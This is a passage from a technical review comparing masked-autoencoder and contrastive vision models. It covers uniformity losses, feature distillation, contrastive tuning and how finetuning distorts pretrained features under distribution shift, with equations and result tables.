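$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\cdot h(x^+)\big] - \varepsilon,$$

where $h$ is the output of the whole autoencoder, $x$ and $x^+$ are visible parts that share a possible hidden part, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best ordinary autoencoder with the same decoder. A low MAE loss therefore implies well-aligned outputs. To extend the result from the outputs to the encoder's features, they also have to assume that the decoder roughly preserves distances.

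Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, extend the analysis. Because two real patches are never identical, they replace patches with codes from a tokenizer to estimate how often hidden parts match. Masking more of the image connects more images of the same class, but it also hides what distinguishes the classes. Weighing these effects, they estimate that the best masking ratio is about 80%, close to MAE's 75%.

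A joint-embedding network trained only to pull views of the same image together could output the same vector for every image. MAE can't do this, because one vector can't reconstruct different images, but it can still reconstruct them from features that vary along a single direction. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of images that each consist of one patch repeated many times. The encoder can map each image to its own point on a line, and a flexible decoder can recover the patch from that point. Reconstruction is perfect, but a linear classifier can only divide the line into one interval per class, so it fails if the classes are mixed along the line.

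Zhang, Wang and Wang measured collapse with the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the feature matrix divided by the sum of all its singular values. The effective rank fell steadily during MAE pretraining on ImageNet-100. Features with a low effective rank can still contain class information. In the lighting example, the two-dimensional code has an effective rank of only 1.36, yet its classes are perfectly separable.

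Their remedy, U-MAE, adds a uniformity loss to the MAE loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{U-MAE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $x$ and $x^-$ are visible parts of independently drawn images. If the features vary along uncorrelated directions with variances $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and mean 0, the expected value is $\sum_j v_j^2$. For the lighting example, that is $100^2 + 1^2 = 10{,}001$, nearly all of it from lighting. The encoder can lower this loss by shrinking the lighting coordinate, and the decoder can enlarge it again without harming the reconstruction.

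Both papers report the same main results, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 200 epochs of pretraining on the ImageNet datasets.

| Dataset and network | MAE, probe (%) | U-MAE, probe (%) | MAE, finetuned (%) | U-MAE, finetuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B | 61.2 | 67.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-L | 64.4 | 72.8 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B | 55.4 | 58.5 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
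| ImageNet-1K, ViT-L | 62.2 | 65.8 | 83.3 | 83.2 |

The uniformity loss raised every probe score and left finetuning unchanged, as one would expect if it makes existing information easier to use. But on ImageNet-1K it narrowed ViT-B's probe gap only from 27.5 points to 24.5, so this kind of collapse seems to explain a small part of the gap. The baseline is also weak, since He et al. reached 68.0% with 1600 epochs, and the table doesn't show whether the loss would still help after pretraining that long. The choice of $\lambda$ also matters, since raising it to 0.1 lowered the ImageNet-100 probe score to 45.1%.

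Zhang and colleagues' 2026 extension adds tests on other datasets. After full finetuning, U-MAE beat MAE by 3.4 points on iNaturalist 2021 (69.4% to 66.0%), but by only 0.3 on birds and 0.5 on cars, so the better spread may sometimes help finetuning too. With frozen features, U-MAE gained 11 to 22 points on 15 kinds of corrupted ImageNet images. Those gains need replication because they are surprisingly large next to the 3 to 4 points on clean images.

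Low rank isn't always a disadvantage either. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) measures a different effective rank, which estimates how many directions of change in the input a layer responds to. This rank drops sharply in the middle of CLIP and of DINOv2, a joint-embedding model with strong frozen features. In MAE it stays high until the final projection layer. This pattern fits a problem at MAE's output better than a loss of variety throughout the network.

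### How far the linear theory carries over

Balestriero and LeCun prove that their linear analysis applies to a sufficiently flexible nonlinear encoder at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. SimMIM is the closest real case because it has a linear decoder and a low probe score. But it masks its input, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the mask tokens in its encoder could separately lower the score.

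Each of ViT-B's patch tokens holds as many numbers as its patch has colour values, so MAE's encoder isn't forced to discard information for lack of dimensions, as a one-dimensional code is. The lighting example with a two-dimensional code is therefore the better model of MAE, because class information can survive in it, but in a form that a probe uses poorly. That example has no patch tokens to pool, so it can't explain why attentive pooling helps MAE so much.

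He and colleagues also trained MAE to predict normalised pixels, which removes differences in brightness and contrast between patches from the prediction task. This barely raised MAE's probe score, so those differences are probably not the main obstacle, and the example should not be taken too literally. Other high-variance content, such as backgrounds, could still be a problem.

*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* tested some of its predictions on ViTs. As in the linear model, larger patches made the network use information from farther away. The masking ratio affected this distance much less than the linear model predicts, and probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no clear trend with the masking ratio. A linear MAE has to reconstruct every image with the same weights, whereas the ViT adapted to each image, for example by using information from a rider's shirt to reconstruct part of a horse. PCA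 describes only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it can't predict which features such an adaptive network will learn.

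## Retraining models to raise one score without the other

Masked and contrastive models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a cause. Several groups therefore tested causes more directly by retraining a finished model to fix one suspected weakness, or by changing one part of a pretraining method, and then measuring the scores again. If linear separability and good finetuning have separate causes, it should be possible to change one score without changing the other much.

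### Copying a model's features into a new network

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Rivals Masked Image Modeling in Fine-tuning via Feature Distillation*, wanted joint-embedding models to finetune better. Their method, feature distillation, has these steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained model (the teacher) and start a new network (the student) from random weights.
2. Give both networks the same view of an unlabelled ImageNet image.
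3. Normalise each of the teacher's output tokens by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result $\hat t$.
4. Pass each of the student's output tokens $s$ through a linear layer $g$, which allows the two networks to have different widths.
5. Update the student and $g$ to reduce the difference $e = g(s) - \hat t$ in every coordinate.
6. After 300 epochs, discard the teacher and evaluate the student.

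The loss for each coordinate, with $\beta = 2$, is

$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} e^2/(2\beta) & \text{if } |e| \le \beta \\ |e| - \beta/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss grows only linearly for large errors, so a few extreme coordinates can't dominate training. The normalisation lets the same settings work for teachers whose features differ greatly in scale.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy before and after distillation. EsViT is a joint-embedding method, and Swin-B is an earlier version of SwinV2-B.

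| Teacher | Network | Linear probe (%) | Finetuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-B | 78.2 → 76.1 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| EsViT | Swin-B | 81.3 → 80.4 | 83.9 → 85.1 |
| CLIP | ViT-B | 79.5 → 80.3 | 82.9 → 84.9 |
| CLIP | ViT-L | 83.5 → 84.8 | 86.1 → 87.7 |
| DeiT (trained on labels) | ViT-B | – | 81.8 → 83.0 |
| MAE | ViT-B | – | 83.6 → 83.8 |

For the two joint-embedding teachers, finetuned accuracy rose by about a point while probe accuracy fell. DINO's student and SimMIM both finetune to 83.8%, although the student's probe score is 19 points higher.

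DINO's student was trained only to match DINO's output, without labels or any images beyond those DINO had trained on. It therefore probably didn't learn much about object classes that DINO hadn't already learned. More likely, its weights produce similar features but are easier to finetune.

A network that computes $w_1 w_2 x$ shows how that can happen. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both output $x$, so a probe gets the same score with either pair. Suppose we finetune the network to output 2 when $x = 1$, with loss $(w_1 w_2 - 2)^2/2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the output moves to 1.21 after one step and settles at 2. If we start from $(10, 0.1)$, it jumps to 11, then to −71, and diverges.

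Wei and colleagues call this property "optimization friendliness" and looked for signs of it in the networks. In the late layers of DINO, CLIP and DeiT, the attention heads had similar attention distances. In the students, the distances varied more, and attention depended more on the relative positions of patches. Adding random noise to the weights also generally raised the students' loss less than the original models' loss. MAE already had varied heads and a fairly flat loss, which would explain why distillation improved it by only 0.2 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that masked models' finetuning scores are mainly due to optimization friendliness.

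That is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. One variation tests head diversity more directly. When all the student's layers shared one set of learned weights for relative positions, the heads were the most diverse, but DINO's student finetuned only 0.2 points better than with ordinary position encoding.

Alternatively, the student may have learned more about each patch. In 100-epoch runs, a student that imitated only DINO's class token reached 82.2% after finetuning, one that imitated the average over patches reached 82.8%, and one that imitated every token reached 83.6%. All three students got the same amount of training, so extra training can't explain these differences. DINO's own loss applies only to the class token, so distillation may help partly by training every patch token directly.

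Some of the gain may also come from differences in evaluation. The "before" scores for DINO and DeiT match those in the original papers, which used a different finetuning recipe. If Wei and colleagues reused those scores, the change in recipe could account for part of the one-point gain. If the student's probe used a different readout from the one behind DINO's 78.2%, that could explain some of the student's lower probe score.

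In the same comparison, SimMIM on Swin-B scored 24.8% with a linear probe and 84.8% after finetuning, a gap of 60 points. EsViT, on the same architecture, scored 81.3% and 83.9%.

### A short contrastive stage after masked pretraining

Lehner, Alkin and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Tuning*, worked on the opposite problem, making MAE's features useful without many labels. Their method, MAE-CT, first pretrains an MAE in the usual way. It then replaces the decoder with a small network (the head) and trains the head for 20 epochs with a contrastive loss while the encoder stays frozen. Finally, it trains the head and the upper half of the encoder together for 20 to 80 epochs. The lower half (12 of the 24 blocks in ViT-L) stays frozen.

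The loss uses neighbours as well as altered views. For each image $i$ in a batch, the method searches 65,536 stored head outputs from earlier images for the most similar ones and picks one of the top few at random. Call it $n_i$. With $z_j^+$ as the head's output for another view of image $j$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(n_i \cdot z_i^+/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(n_i \cdot z_j^+/\tau)}.$$

The retraining pulls each image towards a different but similar image and pushes it away from the others in the batch, so similar images form clusters. When the only alterations were cropping and flipping, leaving out the pull towards similar images reduced ViT-L's probe score to 70.6%, below that of the original MAE.

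Training the head first also mattered, because a random head would have sent poor gradients into the encoder. Skipping that step cut ViT-L's nearest-neighbour accuracy from 77.4% to 68.1%. The number of encoder blocks retrained mattered less. Retraining the last six gave a probe score of 79.8%, compared with 80.2% for the last 12. This fits the earlier finding that finetuning a few blocks recovers most of MAE's finetuned accuracy.

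MIM-Refiner, the later method of Alkin and colleagues, attaches a separate contrastive head to each of the last eight blocks of ViT-L, or the last 12 of ViT-H's 32, and adds up their losses. It first trains the heads for 20 epochs with the encoder frozen, then trains the heads and encoder together for another 20 to 30. In this second stage, it freezes blocks only in a model with two billion weights, and it uses smaller learning rates for earlier blocks.

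The extra heads are used because MAE's best features aren't always in the encoder's last blocks. Alkin and colleagues froze an MAE, trained a small decoder after every block, and compared reconstruction loss with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Early blocks improved both, while middle blocks improved accuracy a lot and reconstruction only slightly. In the late blocks of ViT-L and ViT-H, reconstruction improved faster again and accuracy fell. This fits He and colleagues' explanation that the encoder's last blocks do some of the reconstruction when the decoder is too small. Heads on earlier blocks let the contrastive loss start from features that reconstruction hasn't yet degraded.

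Most of the gain from the contrastive stage comes with a single head. Extra heads on the middle blocks add only a little, though they add more in the deeper network. For a ViT-L pretrained with data2vec 2.0, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 51.8% before the contrastive stage to 80.2% after it with one head, and to 81.0% with eight. For the deeper ViT-H, it rose from 48.0% to 80.7% with one head and 82.3% with 12.

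The next table gives accuracy before and after each method's contrastive stage, using the versions with colour changes and other strong augmentations.

| Starting model | Method | Linear probe (%) | 1 label per class (%) | 1% of labels (%) | 10% of labels (%) | Finetuned, all labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | MAE-CT | 66.7 → 76.9 | 14.0 → 37.5 | 54.2 → 63.3 | 73.4 → 74.6 | 83.2 → 83.2 |
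| MAE, ViT-L | MAE-CT | 75.9 → 81.5 | 14.3 → 49.6 | 67.7 → 74.2 | 79.3 → 80.4 | 85.4 → 85.6 |
| MAE, ViT-H | MAE-CT | 78.0 → 82.2 | 9.0 → 50.1 | 70.0 → 75.0 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 86.5 → 86.6 |
| MAE, ViT-L | MIM-Refiner | 77.5 → 82.8 | 14.3 → 57.8 | 67.7 → 76.1 | 79.3 → 81.2 | 85.7 → 85.6 |
| MAE, ViT-H | MIM-Refiner | 78.2 → 83.7 | 7.2 → 59.5 | 72.8 → 77.4 | 81.2 → 82.1 | 86.7 → 86.9 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-H | MIM-Refiner | 80.4 → 84.7 | 21.6 → 64.2 | 77.6 → 78.1 | 83.3 → 83.5 | 86.6 → 86.8 |

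(MIM-Refiner's probe can use the last four blocks, so its scores aren't quite comparable with MAE-CT's.)

Probe accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, while finetuned accuracy with all the labels changed by at most 0.2 points. With one label per class, accuracy rose by 24 to 52 points, and the gain shrank steadily as labels were added. This makes sense if the contrastive stage makes changes without labels that finetuning can make itself when it has enough labels.

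Refinement improved classification but slightly lowered some other scores. In detection tests on COCO, Alkin and colleagues found that it lowered average precision for all three ViT-L models they tried, by 0.1 to 0.5 points, though they write that they found no setting where refinement was undesirable. They also finetuned MAE's ViT-L on VTAB tasks with 1,000 labels each. Refinement raised accuracy from 35.1% to 49.1% on scene recognition but lowered it from 93.9% to 88.4% on locating a shape. For ViT-H, the shape score rose slightly, so refinement doesn't consistently hurt performance on geometric tasks.

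MAE-CT adds at most 10% to the compute of MAE pretraining, according to Lehner and colleagues. MIM-Refiner trains for few epochs, but each takes more compute because it encodes two full crops and ten small ones per image. For ViT-L, this is equivalent to encoding about 3.8 full images per training image in each epoch, or 115 over 30 epochs. MAE's encoder processes the equivalent of 400 over its 1600 epochs, so refinement adds more than a quarter to the encoder's compute, not counting the preparation of the heads.

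### Changing what a masked model predicts

Both contrastive stages start from a model that has already finished masked pretraining. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (March 2026) changes the target of the masked pretraining itself. Its method, Bootleg, gives a student encoder about 29% of the patches and a teacher the whole image. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. A small predictor then predicts the teacher's features for the hidden patches. I-JEPA uses only the teacher's last block as the target, whereas Bootleg uses several blocks. For ViT-B, it normalises the outputs of blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12 and joins them into one vector.

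The idea is that features from late blocks are more abstract, while those from early blocks stay close to the image. A network that predicts only its own final features can drift towards trivial ones. Over 1,200 epochs of training ViT-S, nearest-neighbour accuracy kept rising when the targets came from several blocks, but began to fall after about 200 epochs when they came only from the last block.

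The Bootleg researchers scored all the models below with I-JEPA's linear protocol and a single finetuning recipe based on MAE's.

| Network | MAE, probe (%) | I-JEPA, probe (%) | Bootleg, probe (%) | MAE, finetuned (%) | I-JEPA, finetuned (%) | Bootleg, finetuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 53.0 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| ViT-B | 68.9 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
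| ViT-L | 76.9 | 70.2 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.4 |

Bootleg scores higher than I-JEPA on the probe, by 12.5 points for ViT-S, 7.4 for ViT-B and 9.0 for ViT-L, where the comparison is with the better of two I-JEPA runs. It also scores higher after finetuning, by 0.9, 1.2 and 3.4 points respectively.

Bootleg's leads over I-JEPA on the larger networks are probably inflated. I-JEPA's original ViT-B and ViT-L weights aren't public, so Bootleg retrained both models, and its versions scored well below the 72.9% and 77.5% that I-JEPA reported. Against those reported scores, Bootleg would lead by 4.0 points on ViT-B and 1.7 on ViT-L. The evaluation itself seems sound, because it reproduced I-JEPA's published ViT-H score to within 0.2 points.

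The comparison with MAE on ViT-B and ViT-L is more reliable because it uses the official weights. Bootleg again scores higher in every column. But MAE's finetuning scores in this comparison are about a point lower than He and colleagues reported, and their 85.9% for ViT-L would put MAE half a point ahead of Bootleg.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence about causes. The researchers pretrained an MAE ViT-S for 300 epochs and changed it in stages. A linear probe on the class token scored 47.0% for the plain MAE and 50.7% once they hid large rectangles instead of scattered patches. Then replacing the pixel targets with the teacher's hidden-layer features raised the score to 62.9%, a gain of 12.2 points without a contrastive loss or a second view of the image. This supports Balestriero and LeCun's argument that predicting pixels is itself an obstacle to useful frozen features.

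The same change of target raised accuracy with an attentive probe by 6.1 points, from 66.0% to 72.1%. Roughly half of the linear gain therefore seems to come from making information easier to read, and the rest from features that are better even for a stronger probe. The experiment doesn't include finetuned scores.

The effect of the target also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Adding Bootleg's targets to I-JEPA raised attentive-probe accuracy by 7.0 points, but adding them after all of Bootleg's other changes raised it by only 0.4. The researchers suggest that the targets mainly stabilise training, which matters less once the masking and other settings are good.

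### How much the contrastive stage can have added

Distillation raised DINO's finetuned score but lowered its probe score, while a contrastive stage raised MAE's probe score without changing its finetuned score. Either score can therefore rise without the other. Distilling CLIP improved both scores, as did replacing MAE with Bootleg, so good finetuning doesn't require a low probe score. Researchers can remove MAE's wide gap between the two scores without lowering its finetuned accuracy on ImageNet.

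This is weaker evidence about what MAE's features contained before the extra training, because MAE-CT retrains 12 blocks of ViT-L, about 150 million weights, which is enough to learn new features even without labels. The retrained blocks can use only what the frozen lower half passes on, but that is a loose limit, since the raw pixels also contain the class information.

The attentive probe gives a tighter estimate of how much of MAE-CT's gain a probe could get from MAE's existing features. On MAE's ViT-L, Psomas and colleagues got 76.0% with a linear probe and 79.3% with an attentive one. MAE-CT reaches 81.5% with a linear probe, so a small probe could get about 3.3 points of the 5.5-point gain without the contrastive stage. On ViT-B, the attentive probe reached 75.6%, 1.3 points below MAE-CT. The estimate is rough because the attentive probe learns from labels and because an attentive probe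 on the tuned network might score higher than the linear probe did.

The short length of the stage also suggests that MAE supplied most of the features. MoCo v3 scored 77.6% on ViT-L after 300 epochs of contrastive training from random weights, while MAE-CT scored higher with 40 epochs on top of MAE. The most direct control would be to run the same 40 epochs on an untrained network.

Hand-picked augmentations added little on the larger networks. With only cropping and flipping, MAE-CT's ViT-L still reached 80.2%, and with one label per class it scored 51.8%, against 49.6% for the version with colour changes. The colour changes mattered more on ViT-B, which scored 76.9% with them and 73.5% with only cropping and flipping.

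Lehner and colleagues also ran k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors without labels, on the features of photographs of 15 dog breeds. Before contrastive tuning, the clusters from MAE's ViT-H matched the breeds for 18.7% of the images, and some of them separated dogs indoors from dogs outdoors. After contrastive tuning with only cropping and flipping, the match was 94.3%. The background evidently outweighed the breed in MAE's original features, much as lighting outweighed class in the two-number example.

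With few labels, better pooling of MAE's existing features does not match retraining with MAE-CT. On ViT-B with 1% of the ImageNet labels, selective pooling of frozen patches reached 48.3%, finetuning the original MAE reached 54.2%, and finetuning after MAE-CT reached 63.3%. In this setting, the contrastive stage seems to have done more than reformat MAE's features, by learning groupings from unlabelled images that the few labels couldn't teach.

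When all the labels are used, part of MAE's remaining gap between linear probing and finetuning comes from the finetuning recipe. Lehner and colleagues finetuned MAE's ViT-L with only cropping and flipping and got 83.1%. Adding label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and stronger augmentation raised this to 85.8%. MAE-CT's linear probe is therefore 4.3 points below the full recipe but only 1.6 below the simple one. Lehner and colleagues also ran contrastive tuning with labels, so that an image's neighbours always came from its own class. A linear probe on that network scored 83.9%, higher than full finetuning with the same simple augmentation. A linear probe can thus match full finetuning if the features were tuned with labels, though it scored about two and a half points lower when they were tuned without them.

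## When finetuning damages good features

Finetuning changes the pretrained features and can make them worse. Kumar and colleagues found that a finetuned network often does worse than a linear probe on the same pretrained weights when the test images differ from the training images. A finetuned score partly measures what the labelled training did to the features, so it is not a reliable upper estimate of what the pretrained features can do.

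### Ten shifted test sets

Kumar and colleagues trained models on six labelled datasets. They tested each model on new images from the same source (familiar data) and on images that differ from the training set in a known way (shifted data). They used only familiar data to choose learning rates and stopping points.

Finetuning averaged higher than linear probing on familiar data (85.1% vs. 82.9%) but lower on shifted data (59.3% vs. 66.2%). The table gives the scores on shifted data. MoCo-TP is a version of the contrastive method MoCo v2 for satellite images. The ImageNet models are ViT-Bs, and the rest are ResNet-50s.

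| Pretraining | Training images | Shifted test images | Linear probe (%) | Finetuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | CIFAR-10 | STL, same classes from another dataset | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| MoCo v2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| MoCo v2 | Entity-30 | Other subtypes of the 30 classes | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| MoCo v2 | Living-17 | Other subtypes of the 17 animals | 82.2 | 77.8 |
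| MoCo-TP | Satellite, North America | Satellite, Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| CLIP | DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-R, art and cartoons | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-A, hard photographs | 45.7 | 27.8 |

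The probe did better than finetuning on eight of the ten test sets. The two exceptions imitate the original data most closely, so they are hardly shifted.

Most of the average difference comes from CLIP, which learned from captioned images. The probe's mean lead is 12.9 points on the five CLIP rows and 0.9 on the five contrastive ones (about 3.5 without CIFAR-10.1). Models that learned from images alone still show the effect, but it is much smaller than the overall average.

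Whether finetuning does worse than linear probing on shifted images also depends on the quality of the features. With a MoCo v1 network that scored 10% worse on ImageNet, finetuning reached 71% on the shifted Living-17 images, while the probe reached 66%.

### How a new classifier distorts the features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ computes $k$ features from an input with $d$ coordinates, and $v$ is the classifier. (It predicts a number instead of a class, which makes the mathematics easier.) With the squared loss $L$ summed over the training examples, the gradient for the features is

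$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v \sum_i (v \cdot Bx_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top.$$

Every update to $B$ is built from the training inputs $x_i$, so it leaves $Bu$ unchanged for any direction $u$ perpendicular to all of them. Finetuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data contain. The classifier meanwhile adapts to the changed features, so it makes errors on inputs that depend on the unchanged ones.

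For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has learned exactly this feature, $B = (1, 1)$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with output 1. A linear probe learns the weight $v = 1$ on this feature and gives the correct output for every input.

Finetuning starts with a new classifier, say $v = 0$. Gradient descent with very small steps raises $v$ and $b_1$, the first entry of $B$, together. It keeps $b_1^2 - v^2 = 1$ and stops when $v b_1 = 1$, at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The network now gets the training input right, but for $(0, 1)$, whose feature hasn't changed, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. If the classifier starts at $v = 2$ instead, the output for $(0, 1)$ ends at 1.82. Neither run reaches $v = 1$ at any point, so stopping early doesn't help.

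The general theorem assumes that:

- the correct output is exactly $v_\star \cdot B_\star x$, for some ideal features $B_\star$ and classifier $v_\star$;
- the pretrained features $B_0$ lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $B_\star$, up to rotation;
- the training inputs span a space $S$ of fewer than $d - k$ dimensions, while the shifted inputs vary in all $d$;
- every direction that the pretrained features respond to lies at least partly outside $S$;
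- training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

Then, at every moment of finetuning, the expected squared error on shifted data satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right).$$

Here $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the correct linear function, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in their least variable direction. The angle $\theta$ is the largest principal angle between the pretrained feature space and the directions missing from training. The quantity $\varphi$ measures how far the classifier's starting value is from the ideal value, where $\varphi^2 = |(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2|$.

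With perfect features, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the bound is positive whenever $\varphi$ is, so finetuning always makes errors on shifted data. A linear probe makes none if the training inputs also cover the feature directions. With imperfect features, Kumar and colleagues prove under similar conditions that finetuning has the lower error on familiar data, because it can correct the features for that data. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees that finetuning makes errors on shifted data.

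Measurements on real networks fit this only loosely. After finetuning on Living-17, the features of familiar images had moved by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but they still moved 89% as far, whereas in the small example they don't move at all. This is presumably because familiar and shifted images, such as photographs of different bears, share many directions.

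### Fitting the probe before finetuning

The theorem suggests making $\varphi$ small before changing the features. Kumar and colleagues do this by fitting a linear probe first and then finetuning the whole network, a method they call LP-FT. In the small example, the classifier then starts at $v = 1$, where the training error is already zero, so finetuning leaves the weights unchanged.

LP-FT averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, outperforming both linear probing and ordinary finetuning in each case. It beat ordinary finetuning by 0.6 points on familiar data and 9.6 on shifted data. On ImageNet, the two methods used the same amount of compute. LP-FT also moved the features much less than ordinary finetuning did, by a factor of nearly 20 on Living-17.

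The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, so it doesn't explain why the method works with real ones. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) adds a second reason, using an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear in its weights. Probing makes the predictions more accurate, which shrinks the gradients. It also makes the classifier's weights larger. Both effects reduce how much the features change during finetuning.

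The remedy can fall short when the features lack something the task needs. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that already has $m$ of the $m + 1$ features behind the labels and has to learn the last one. A linear probe can't learn that feature, so its best weights for the existing features also compensate for the missing one. Those weights are wrong once the network has learned the missing feature. Finetuning then has to readjust them, and the features still get distorted.

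In their simulation, with 20 known features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first and then deteriorated. To measure the damage, they refitted the output weights to the pretraining task, so that a badly adapted classifier wouldn't be mistaken for harm to the features. By this measure, LP-FT eventually distorted the features about as much as full finetuning did. Two other methods nearly avoided the damage and still learned the new feature. One uses a much lower learning rate for the feature layer than for the output layer, and the other penalises distance from the pretrained weights.

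Kumar and colleagues had tried milder versions of both on Living-17. Accuracy on shifted images was 80.4% with a classifier learning rate ten times higher and 80.0% with the penalty, compared with 77.7% for ordinary finetuning and 82.6% for LP-FT. The two papers don't necessarily conflict. The probe alone reached 82.2% on Living-17, so the pretrained features probably already had most of what the task needed.

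### How much was the optimiser

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same first author, considerably weakens the case against finetuning. It compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the AdamW optimiser. The results below are for a CLIP ViT-B, averaged over five datasets with shifted test sets.

| Training method | Familiar data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
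|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 71.5 |
| Finetuning, SGD | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| Finetuning, SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1 | 75.9 |
| Finetuning, AdamW | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| LP-FT, SGD | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| LP-FT, AdamW | 92.2 | 75.7 |

With SGD, the probe beats finetuning on shifted data by 3.6 points, matching the original pattern. With AdamW, finetuning wins by 4.5 points, and fitting the probe first no longer helps. The probe still beats AdamW finetuning on Living-17 (86.2% to 82.8%), but not on any of the other four datasets.

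The cause seems to be the layer that turns patches into tokens, which holds less than 1% of the weights. Its gradients at the start of finetuning are much larger than other layers' gradients, so SGD changes it too much. Freezing this layer made SGD perform as well as AdamW. In a controlled experiment on ResNets, the large gradients came mainly from pretraining with AdamW and then switching to SGD.

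The study's self-supervised model, a DINO ViT-B, behaved similarly. Its accuracy on shifted data was 68.2% with SGD, 70.7% with AdamW, and 71.9% with SGD when the first layer was frozen. So finetuning can damage good features, but much of the damage is avoidable.

### One finetuned score, two different networks

A network can lose good features during finetuning and still get a high finetuned score. Ordinary finetuning and LP-FT both brought the same CLIP network to 81.7% on ImageNet. But the averages that Kumar and colleagues report imply that LP-FT scored about 61% over the four shifted ImageNet test sets, while ordinary finetuning scored 48%.

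A low finetuned score can also come from the finetuning recipe. When Kumar, Shen and colleagues finetuned CLIP models on DomainNet sketches with SGD, the ViT-L scored 84.3% on familiar images and the ViT-B 88.8%, which makes the larger model look worse. With AdamW, the ViT-L scored 96.9% and the ViT-B 95.0%. On the shifted images, switching to AdamW raised the ViT-L's score from 60.8% to 93.8%. The pretrained weights were the same each time, so this 33-point gain doesn't reflect any difference in the pretrained representation.

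The ImageNet comparisons of masked and contrastive models test on familiar data, where finetuning usually wins. This supports using the scores as measures of accuracy on ImageNet. In the first study, finetuning beat the probe on five of six familiar test sets. The exception was DomainNet, where the probe scored 89.4% and finetuning scored 84.5%, but the later results suggest that the optimiser was badly chosen.

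But the reply doesn't make the finetuned score a good measure of the pretrained features. When test images resemble the training images, a network that fits the training distribution scores well whether it kept its pretrained features or replaced them.

The shifted-data result may not apply to the masked autoencoder (MAE). The theorem requires features that are already close to ideal for a linear classifier, and MAE's are not, so finetuning could well be the better choice on shifted data too. Neither of the two studies tested a masked model. MAE's published scores also come from models finetuned with AdamW and lower learning rates in earlier layers, which should limit the kind of damage that SGD caused.

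### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that finetuning can reduce robustness, but not that it always does. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) finetuned a CLIP ViT-B on DomainNet sketches with several methods designed to preserve robustness. The original CLIP can classify images without further training by matching them to class names, and in preliminary tests none of the finetuned models beat it on photographs, paintings and clip art. On iWildCam, where the original CLIP does poorly, they argue that staying close to the pretrained weights is a handicap. This fits the condition that the features must be good to begin with.

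DINOv3, a joint-embedding model from 2025, shows a similar pattern in fake-image detection. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025), finetuning a ViT-L on 360,000 real and 360,000 generated images brought no consistent improvement on fakes from other generators, and a linear probe did about as well. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that full finetuning on 5,123 images collapsed for ViT-S and ViT-B, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, up to 1) of 0.221 and 0.110. The paper suggests that finetuning may have overwritten what the model learned in pretraining, but it also describes the training as unstable, so the low scores could instead be failures of optimisation.

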